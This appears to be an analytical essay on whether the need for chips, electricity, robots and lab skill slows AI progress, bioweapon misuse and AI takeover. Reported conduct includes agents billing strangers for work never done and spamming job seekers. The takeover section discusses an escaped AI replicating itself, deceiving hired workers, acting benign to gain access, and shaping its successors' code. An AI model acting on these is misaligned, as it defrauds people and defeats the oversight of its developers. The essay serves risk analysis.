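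Narayanan and Cotra give different explanations for why AI agents are unreliable. Narayanan stresses the damage errors can do, which is greater for a wrong purchase than for a poor paragraph in a research report. Cotra suspects that AI lacks a couple of general abilities, mainly noticing its own mistakes and learning from few examples. If she is right, reliability could improve in many jobs at once as soon as AI acquires those abilities. Mona's forgotten orders fit Cotra's explanation, but they aren't evidence of how soon anyone will fix the problem.

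Narayanan doubts that "running a successful company" will ever be a clear test, because success means doing better than competitors, and if they all use the same AI, it gives none of them an advantage. Cotra agrees but points out that people who refused AI advice might then be unable to compete at all. An AI's profits could therefore stay low even as its skill grew, so checking whether firms without AI go out of business would be more informative.

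### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks progress will depend on putting AI to work throughout the economy. According to Transformer, he suspects that AI will need "mind-stretching amounts" of recorded expert work in every field. Transformer also quotes his argument that AI companies would have little reason to build in skills one by one if they expected their models to learn on the job soon. The inference is reasonable but not decisive, because a company might buy skills it can sell this year even if it expected to have a model that learns better in three years.

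Patel has called the likely outcome a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", and it need not be slow. Ten thousand copies of an AI working in ten thousand offices would together gain 27 years of experience every day. If they could learn as they worked and share what they learned, each copy would soon know more about the job than any person. If a decision took a year to show results, they would still have to wait that year, but they could then compare thousands of results at once.

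Reed considers AI's dependence on deployment "great news" because, if AI has to learn in ordinary workplaces, the public will see its abilities grow and the owners of valuable data can set conditions on its use. He concludes that policymakers may be paying too much attention to what AI companies do internally, and he expects even an AI that escaped from a laboratory to flounder at first. Cotra would also prefer AI to need lots of real-world data, because harms would first appear in smaller forms, while people could still correct them. She fears that companies will instead put nearly all their effort into AI research and release only enough products to keep investors interested.

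An agent that is slow to learn legitimate work can still cause harm. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) describes an experiment that gave each of seven models $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing, but Qwen 3.8 had billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it never did, and Grok 4.5 had collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. The experimenters cancelled the invoices and closed the accounts.

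Cotra's reply to Narayanan applies here. Jobs won't all be automated until the most cautious employers, such as hospitals and law firms, adopt AI, but the first serious harm could come from whoever is least cautious.

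## Chips, power and factories

Ten thousand copies of an AI can learn from ten thousand offices only if somebody has built the chips and power supply to run them. AI can help design this equipment, but people or robots still have to build it.

### Three loops with different lags

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods and data, and the main delay is training the next leading model, which takes about three months. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. Factories then have to adopt the new technology and print a stock of better chips, which takes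 many months. In the chip production loop, robots build and run more chip factories, and each round takes years.

The three researchers expect AI to take over the software loop first, then chip research, then chip production. AI companies can record their own software work and train AI on it. Chip research is harder to automate because specialists teach much of it in person, at companies that don't develop AI, and because its experiments need physical hardware. Chip production also includes mining, transport and construction, so automating it requires capable robots.

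| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it can keep accelerating on its own | Room for growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | About 3 months | 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Many months | 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years | 80% | 10⁵ times |

The last column shows how much effective computing power could grow before reaching physical limits, using only energy captured on Earth. Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out regulation and conflict. A loop keeps accelerating only if doubling the effort more than doubles the result. In the past, each doubling of hardware research led to roughly five doublings in the computing a dollar could buy. In production, twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, and any improvement in the robots adds to that.

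They therefore consider the slowest loop the most likely to keep accelerating. If software progress stalled for lack of research compute, growth could resume years later as new factories opened. They also describe a faster scenario, in which software improves a millionfold or more within months and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the hardware delays. How plausible that is depends on what causes the delays.

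### From design to working data centre

Designing an advanced chip usually takes two years or more, though a company with several teams can release new designs more often. A factory can often start printing a new design straight away. A better printing machine takes longer to have an effect, because ASML has to build it and the factory has to install it. Each wafer, a silicon disc that holds many chips, goes through hundreds of steps in sequence, which takes about three months or more. Building a new factory takes years. TSMC started work on its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024.

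The chips also need a data centre to house them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to track the construction of one in China. Workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later. On average, the buildings there took about two years from the start of work on the shell to nearly full operation.

Electrical equipment can take even longer. The waits for memory, transformers and turbines below come from *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. The figure for power lines comes from *Power Hungry Minds*, which summarises the agency's findings from 2025.

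| Item | Typical wait |
| --- | --- |
| High-end memory | 1 to 2 years |
| Electrical transformers, which change the voltage | 2 to 3 years |
| New transmission lines in advanced economies | 4 to 8 years |
| Gas turbines | 5 years |

Growth can still be fast despite these waits, because they can run in parallel and a builder can order years ahead. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre had also doubled every seven months since August 2024.

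The waits matter most when demand jumps unexpectedly. If AI suddenly became useful enough to justify ten times as many chips, nearly all of the next year's supply would still come from existing plants and earlier orders.

### Shortages in late 2026

In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expects high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor that supplies it with data, to remain in short supply until at least the end of 2027. The agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November, also lists delays in connecting data centres to the grid and shortages of power equipment and chip packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit.

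The IEA expects these bottlenecks to slow growth without stopping it. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports the November projection of about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, or growth of roughly 15% a year. Computing can grow much faster than electricity use because software and chips keep getting more efficient. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. But newer uses, such as AI agents and video generation, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

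American developers have tried to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power from gas. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts plans for 177 gigawatts of such capacity, but the IEA expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts to be supplying data centres by 2030. A site without a grid connection needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand to keep the supply reliable, and turbines are scarce. The IEA doubts that onsite gas power is necessarily faster for large numbers of data centres.

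Some of the delay comes from manufacturers' reluctance to build factories that will lose money if the boom ends before they open. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, manufacturers of this equipment are expanding existing factories modestly and building few new ones. Buyers could reduce the risk by paying in advance, as the American government did for Covid-19 vaccines, but new factories would still take years to build.

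### Horinger and Colossus 2

China shows what happens when electricity is plentiful but good chips are not. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing power of the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They worked out how much electricity the servers could use from the cooling equipment visible from space, then estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's chip sales.

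Horinger had an estimated computing power of about 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022. That makes it one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate's 90% confidence interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top figure is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. The gap has since grown. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, and Horinger's estimated capacity is about 5.5% of that.

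Huawei's main chip, the Ascend 910C, has about three-quarters of the performance of Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's recent B200 and B300 have about two and a half times the H100's performance. Somala and Bye (2026) argue in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that American export controls limit Huawei's most important ways to catch up. The controls are a political decision, but they work because Huawei can't quickly replace the foreign technology they block.

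To get round the problem, Huawei plans to connect more chips into each system and to stack circuits vertically, which would fit more into a chip without better printing machines. Epoch AI doesn't expect the first AI chip with stacked circuits until 2030. It expects Huawei's memory shortage to ease sooner. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and this should fall to 11 times by 2028. But computing power would then replace memory as the bottleneck, because Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period.

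Skilled engineers with ample electricity have not been able to make up for missing hardware within a few years. A far more capable AI might do better, but it would also have to test its ideas in a factory.

### What happens if the chips stop coming

A hardware limit need not stop progress, because installed chips keep working and better software gets more out of them. Suppose a company's stock of chips doubles every year, and better software doubles each chip's output every six months. After two years, the company has 4 times as many chips and each achieves 16 times as much, so its effective computing power is 64 times what it was.

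| Supply of chips | Gain from chips after two years | Gain from software | Total | Time to reach 64 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles every year | 4× | 16× | 64× | 2 years |
| Doubles every two years | 2× | 16× | 32× | 2.4 years |
| Frozen | 1× | 16× | 16× | 3 years |
| Frozen, with software progress half as fast | 1× | 4× | 4× | 6 years |

If software progress doesn't depend on new chips, a complete freeze delays the 64-fold gain by only a year. Davidson warns that software might improve only half as fast if training runs stopped growing. Under that assumption, shown in the last row, the delay is four years. The length of the delay therefore depends on how far thought can replace research compute.

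Real chip stocks have grown 3.3-fold a year, faster than in this example. At that rate, chips contribute a factor of about 11 in two years, so losing that growth would have a larger effect. Growth at the largest sites may soon slow. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that this site will hold about 5.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2028, about 3.5 times as many as Colossus 2 has now. If nobody builds a larger site by then, the capacity of the largest site will have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven.

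### How fast could factories copy themselves?

If robots could do all physical work, the chip production loop would be part of a larger one, in which robots, mines and factories could be used to build more robots, mines and factories without waiting for more human workers. Estimates of how long each doubling of this economy would take range from a week to many years.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) puts it at about a year. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, used official tables of what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017, and what equipment and buildings each held. The tables show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machinery it takes to make aluminium. From such data one can calculate how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested its output in more capacity. Binder adds robots and computer chips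 to replace the workers. He finds that they are a small part of the total, and that growth would hardly slow even if they cost ten times as much.

Today's economy grows slowly partly because people consume about four-fifths of its output and extra factories are useless without workers. Robots could staff those factories, which would make reinvestment more productive. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy would double every 20 months even if it reinvested only half its output. He estimates that it would still double in less than two years with construction delays included, assuming no new technology.

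Getting to that point would take longer. Today's economy has hardly any autonomous robots, and Binder expects total output to take several years to double from that starting point. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

Evidence from existing factories also suggests a slow start. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with production doubling every six months, and 570,000 robotic arms, with production doubling about every eight years. The arms are a better guide to mature industry, since most humanoids went to research or marketing. New robot factories can take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Current output of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb,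 would also limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year.

Wartime urgency can greatly speed up manufacturing. American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during mobilisation. Even so, the country needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Denain and Rivière conclude that if demand for robots exploded at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They leave out robots that build robots, and assume that ordinary people run the expansion.

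The two estimates are compatible. Binder mainly calculates how fast a finished robot economy could grow, while Denain and Rivière look at the first few years of building one. Binder's tables are too coarse to show a shortage of one kind of gear. He also assumes robots that can do any physical job, whereas today's best robots still fail at many household chores.

People who expect a transition lasting decades point to the slow electrification of factories. Binder replies that adopting robots would be more like hiring skilled workers, who can fit into existing workplaces. He also calls a few years' delay "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when the necessary AI will arrive. That is fair for a long-range forecast, but a few extra years would matter a great deal to a government trying to respond.

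Others expect doubling times of weeks. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling. They describe AI first directing human workers, followed by machines that reproduce themselves, and finally manufacturing that places individual atoms. Forethought notes that fruit flies, including their brains, can double in days. But fruit flies eat food made by other organisms, while a self-copying factory would need to start from ore and sunlight or depend on industries that supply refined materials.

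In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), the economist Robin Hanson observes that economic growth sped up by a factor of 60 to 250 at each past transition, such as those to farming and to industry. If the world economy now doubles about every 15 years, another such jump would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. The pattern rests on a handful of transitions, and it doesn't explain how anyone could build power stations that quickly.

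The slower loops would also involve more people. A software explosion could leave power with the company that had the most chips. Better chips require cooperation from firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so several governments could slow the process. A robot economy would be harder to restrain. Binder thinks some country would always permit it, because a two-year lead could mean four times the production. Governments also could not rely on controls like those that hold back Huawei, because making reducers doesn't require clean rooms or the nanometre precision that chips do, and Chinese manufacturers are already making more of them.

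## Misuse and takeover: whether the need for physical work protects people

The need for physical work may also slow down a person or an AI trying to do harm. This section covers two threats where that seems likely: a person using AI to make a biological weapon, and an AI system acting against its developers and trying to take control from people altogether.

### Why laboratory skill has been a barrier

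In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway and killed 14 people. Amodei notes that neither the cult nor the other attackers he discusses used a contagious germ, because they could not make or obtain one.

Part of the difficulty is tacit knowledge, which *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes as historically one of the main safeguards against catastrophic misuse. In *Beyond the Desk* (2026), scientists describe relying on sight, touch and smell to work out what has gone wrong. Beginners normally learn this by trying a procedure, waiting days for the cells to grow or die, and asking someone more experienced what happened. AI can't make the cells grow faster, but it might replace the experienced colleague and so reduce the number of failed attempts.

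Amodei adds that people with the skill to release a plague rarely want to. They probably have doctorates, promising careers and a lot to lose. He fears that AI will give the same ability to people who have the motive but not the discipline to train for years.

Some biosecurity researchers think the skill barrier was always lower than it looked. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) separate basic laboratory skills from expert judgement. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with a supervisor, or weeks without one. Learning to follow a whole procedure and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, while learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to harm needs only the basic skills, which are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical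 science in 2022. However, most of those graduates had teachers, and the claim that basic skills are enough is hard to support in public without helping an attacker.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Earlier hands-on studies of AI help were pilots with ten people or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 participants. The nonprofit Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from late June to late August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions switched off.

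The study consisted of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or about a month of full-time work. Participants had a stocked laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions or teacher. Three of the five tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main question was how many participants would complete all three.

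Only nine did, four with AI and five without. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to forecast the result, including virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Almost all 77 had expected a higher number.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
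| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial had too few successes to show that AI was useless. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have missed the effect nearly two times in three.

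The more sensitive measures slightly favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. Amodei has written that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The trial is compatible with a doubling but makes a tripling look unlikely, at least for novices doing lab work.

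Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which would make sense if much of the difficulty lay in seeing how the tasks are done. But five people completed the core tasks in about a month of working time without AI, a teacher or permission to study between sessions. Someone who practised for a year would probably do better. Hong and colleagues caution that they supplied the materials, simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to combine the steps into one project. The trial therefore didn't show that any participant could set up a laboratory or make a virus from start to finish.

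Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. The median answer fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the trial's result. The forecasters said their estimate would roughly double if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

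### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

The trial tested models from the summer of 2025. A researcher who helped to run it wrote for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out during the trial. A team of four had needed more than a year to set it up. Measuring hands-on skill therefore takes longer than building the models, and any such result is out of date when it appears.

A later reading of the participants' notebooks and AI conversations suggests that this matters a great deal. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes an analysis of the DNA task by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND. The task began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. According to the original coding, 56 people in the AI group got that step right and only 12 of them finished the task, which made the bench work look like the main obstacle.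 But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people took a workable plan to the bench. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41%, about twice the 21% that the original coding implied.

AI models had given much of the wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The 41% may overstate the novices' ability, since people who chose the right plan may also have been more careful workers, and some of those who chose a wrong plan would have failed even with the right one. Better answers to old questions also don't show that people would succeed in a laboratory. Even so, the reanalysis makes the original result much less reassuring, because bad advice is an obstacle that new models remove quickly.

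### What laboratories and governments have found since

AI helps beginners far more with planning than with bench work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared non-experts who wrote laboratory plans with and without AI, and reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that AI users had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If a fifth of people wrote a feasible plan using the internet alone, just over half would do so with AI. AISI says that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI help, and that those who used AI more did better. It published no figures for this, and the link may arise because keen participants asked more questions. Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier AI use and success in the cell-growing task.

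In its *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Anthropic judged that its model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company gives the public a version with stronger biological safeguards and restricts a more permissive version to vetted users. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested planning but not laboratory work and found no statistically significant result. Reflection has begun hands-on trials for more capable models.

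*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) treats an attack as a chain of stages and argues that the hardest stage limits the chance of completing it. At present that stage is physical work and tacit knowledge, so the paper argues that large gains in information may not change the real risk much. The hardest stage does cap the risk, but improvements at other stages can still raise it a lot below that cap. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of producing a sound plan and, independently, a 5% chance of carrying it out. The overall chance of success is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. If AI raises the chance of a sound plan to 90%, the overall chance rises ninefold to 4.5%, though it can't exceed 5% unless the physical work gets easier. The overall chance rises by the same factor as the improved stage because the probabilities multiply, whereas the stage times in Amdahl's law add.

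Novices may also be the wrong group to focus on. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that physical execution still holds back lone actors, while organised groups can pool their skills and insiders can bypass checks. States gain less in relative terms because they already have experts, but a small gain could matter more for them. In September, Anthropic published five cases of risky biology research involving Claude. The users in all five were scientists, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026). The scarcity of hands-on skill offers no protection against people who already have it, and Hong and colleagues did not test such people.

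### Renting the skill

People who lack laboratory skills can pay others to do the work. Contract research companies run experiments for customers, and automated laboratories like the one in which GPT-5 tested protein mixtures let customers send instructions by computer. AI companies are already testing how well their models would use such a service. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a simulation that measures how much of a laboratory workflow with harmless organisms GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own.

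Laboratory automation has limits for now. One scientist in *Beyond the Desk* said that AI could help with parts of an experiment but could not plan the whole, because it did not know how the stations in a particular laboratory fit together. This is a fair description of ordinary laboratories, but it is less true of those built for machines to run.

Automation would reduce the skill an attacker needs, but the attacker would have to order the experiment from a company. The company could check its customers' identities and refuse orders, whereas nobody can screen a person practising at home in this way. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes that an independent AI system predict what ordered material would do, stop dangerous requests and alert people. Such checks work only if companies apply them consistently. When Amodei wrote *The Adolescence of Technology*, American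 law did not require companies that make DNA to order to screen for pathogens.

Narayanan also favours this kind of control. In a 2025 conversation, he and Cotra discussed what to do if a trial showed that AI could talk school students through making a deadly virus. Narayanan would concentrate on screening materials and checking buyers' identities, and thought pausing AI development would be one of the least effective responses. He could accept some form of pause if the evidence were compelling and the pause would keep the ability from attackers.

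### How much the delay is worth against an attacker

Bench work prevents some attacks because people give up on it. Amodei calls the gap between what bad actors could do and what they actually do the best objection to his own worries, since most disturbed individuals may lack the patience for a process that takes months. He still thinks this gap is "very flimsy protection", because the motive "only has to materialize once" and terrorists have spent years on other plots.

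The arithmetic supports him. If people make *N* independent serious attempts, each with a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. With a hundred attempts and a one in a thousand chance for each, that is about 9.5%. If AI doubles the chance per attempt, the overall chance rises to about 18%. If AI also doubles the number of attempts by persuading more people that it is worth trying, the overall chance rises to about 33%, even though each attempt still has a 499 in 500 chance of failing.

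The need to learn by hand mainly delays a persistent attacker. If Jia and colleagues are right about which skills matter, the delay is weeks or months. Safeguards on AI models add to it, but AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested. However, the time its experts needed rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Models that anyone can download and modify are much harder to protect, and in late 2025 they were four to eight months behind the best closed models.

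An attacker doing the physical work is also hard to spot, because practising basic biology looks the same whatever the purpose, and hundreds of thousands of people do it. The attacker stands out only when ordering something few people have a reason to want, and only if the supplier checks. So the delay is most useful if governments use it to make suppliers check orders, and to prepare vaccines and early detection. Amodei expects defence to stay harder than attack in biology, because germs spread by themselves while vaccination has to be organised.

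### Reed's board game

An AI acting for itself would start with plenty of knowledge but no means of doing physical work. Reed expects that an AI that escaped after a year of improving itself in a data centre would fail quickly. He compares it to his own record at *Twilight Imperium*, a strategy board game that takes about twelve hours. He plays rarely, so he spends weeks beforehand studying other players' advice and planning every round. About five minutes into the game, the plan has almost no predictive value. By the second round he has lost his fleets, and his intended allies are conquering his home system.

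Reed calls this forecast optimistic, and it describes only the most common outcome. Some evidence supports it. The AI agents that tried to run shops and websites also did much worse with real people than in simulation. AISI has tested skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power. The best model of early 2023 succeeded at less than 5% of these tasks, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded at more than 60%. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a model would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

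Those tests are more than a year old, and OpenAI's latest models have since broken into a hardened simulated company network. Reed's comparison is weakest for hacking, because an AI can practise it in a data centre against systems that respond like real ones. The comparison also leaves out what a player learns from one game to the next. Reed learns slowly because he seldom plays, whereas an escaped AI could try many small schemes at once and lose little when one failed. Its failures would leave traces, though, such as complaints from victims and frozen bank accounts.

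Narayanan thinks developers should assume that every model can escape and copy itself, rather than rely on escape being difficult. If weak models get out first, people can build up defences against them, much as an immune system does, and use better AI to strengthen those defences as the escaped models improve. Cotra worries that this relies on some AIs to restrain others. If the AIs were very powerful and badly misaligned, they might cooperate against people.

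### Who keeps the power on?

An AI that escaped would still run on chips that people make and electricity that people supply. If it killed or disabled everyone, its data centres would lose power as soon as fuel ran out or equipment failed with nobody to repair it. The chips would last longer. If a tenth of them failed each year and nobody replaced them, 59% would still work after five years. So the AI would need workers to keep the power on almost immediately, but wouldn't need chip factories until later.

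This is a deterrent rather than a physical obstacle. It gives an AI a strong reason not to destroy the people it depends on, but only if the AI plans for its own survival. Amodei doubts that a dangerous AI would necessarily plan so coherently. He imagines one that concludes it is playing a video game in which the goal is to eliminate the other players, or that develops something like a paranoid personality. The prospect of losing its power supply might not deter such a system.

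Depending on workers also doesn't prevent anyone from ruling them. Every dictator depends on people to grow food and run power stations. Amodei considers the lack of a body the best argument against an AI takeover, but he points out that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. The AI that runs the Stockholm café already works through human staff. Employees of a front company might not know they worked for an AI, or what their work was for. An AI that had to hire and persuade people would still be much less secure than one with its own machines, because employees can tell others, refuse or quit.

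An AI could also wait for companies to build robot factories for ordinary commercial reasons, instead of building the first one itself. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories could be making millions of humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged. Those robots would need to be far more reliable than today's before they could maintain a power grid, and replacing the whole supply chain for chips would take longer still. Amodei adds that an AI could speed up robotics research or take over existing machines, such as self-driving cars.

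An AI that waits risks being replaced, which people who make this argument seldom discuss. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and by the end of November testers were using Fable 5.2. At that pace, an AI that waited five years would have about twenty successors. Its aims would survive only if it kept a copy of itself running unnoticed or if each new model shared them. Developers could prevent the aims from being passed on by training each model independently of the last. But AI already writes much of the code that produces the next model, which gives it an opportunity to influence its successors without any physical work.

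That kind of sabotage belongs with the harms that need only computers. Amodei reports that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened on a large scale, including for state espionage. He worries less about cyberattacks than about biological attacks, because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up. The need for physical work doesn't delay these computer-only harms, except where the attacker wants to damage something physical.

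Dependence on human industry delays the point at which an AI attempting a takeover could do without people, probably by years, but it doesn't prevent the AI from gaining influence before then. It might make the attempt more visible, since an AI that acts through people has to pay, persuade or deceive them, and an AI that predicts it may be replaced could act before it is ready. But a careful AI could look like a useful product throughout that time, because behaving well would be the best way to get more access.

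## Safety tests and warning signs: whether slower progress would make AI safer

If an AI would need years before it could operate without people, that delay protects people only if they use it to find and fix what is wrong with the AI. Whether they can do so depends on how soon warning signs appear and whether anyone can act on them.

### Small failures before large ones

Many dangerous technologies became safer because early failures were small enough to learn from. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading probably contributed to the crash. Regulators responded with new limits such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast.

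Another of their examples is a program from Epic, a hospital software company. It was supposed to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on the suspicions of the doctors it was meant to alert. Testing didn't reveal this flaw, but the errors affected one patient at a time, and a hospital could stop using the program.

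Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI in general to follow this pattern. In their guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. Governments and firms therefore have many chances to intervene, and needn't "fret as much" about how fast capabilities grow. If hospitals and banks adopt AI slowly, the rest can learn from the early adopters' mistakes.

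In a 2025 discussion, Cotra asked Narayanan why he expected plenty of warning. He thinks progress will be continuous by default, and that people can make it more continuous by measuring risks as they grow. If a danger did arrive without warning, he thinks it would most likely be because people had measured the wrong things. He added that governments can't justify costly precautions against sudden dangers with no measurable signs, just as they can't justify them against the possibility that aliens will land tomorrow. That is a fair point, but it doesn't make a sudden danger less likely.

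Some people who expect much faster progress would lengthen the delay on purpose. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human ratings, thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think most of the necessary delay already exists in the world.

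### The first harm and the last job

Cotra objects that slow adoption delays the last job to be automated, but not necessarily the first serious harm. Some arithmetic shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose 100 organisations each take ten years on average to adopt a certain use of AI. Suppose also that they decide independently, and that each one still holding out is equally likely to adopt in any given month. On average, the wait for the first adopter is 10/100 of a year, or about five weeks. The wait for the last is

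10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 52 years

Doubling everyone's caution would delay the last adoption by another 52 years, but the first by only five weeks. These numbers are only an illustration, because real organisations copy one another. But we clearly can't infer much from a long average delay about when the first reckless user will appear.

Narayanan replied that the worst dangers Cotra has in mind, such as engineered pandemics, exist without AI, and that it is unclear how much AI adds to them. He would accept that some level of AI is too dangerous to build if attackers gained more than defenders as AI improved. In April 2025 he saw no evidence of this in any field. AISI's recent tests of OpenAI's models didn't compare attackers with defenders, because nobody was defending the simulated network.

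Cotra's distinction doesn't imply that the first harm will be large. A careless user usually has less money and power than a careful institution, so the harm may be small enough to serve as a warning. How bad it is depends on how capable AI is by the time careless people can use it.

### Progress that outsiders cannot see

Cotra fears that companies will concentrate on AI research, in which case years of progress could reach the public all at once. Narayanan thinks this is unlikely, but he strongly supports requiring companies to disclose how they use AI internally, which would show whether she is right.

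Some of the change inside AI companies has been very fast. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper whose many co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, cites Anthropic figures showing that in August, AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. People who followed only Anthropic's products could not have seen this change directly.

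Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a company has crossed its own warning thresholds. Anthropic's policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as a pace at least twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. The company wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from this that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in its investigation and did not see the unredacted report. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up, so the public can't determine whether the threshold has been met.

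### When trial and error gives no warning

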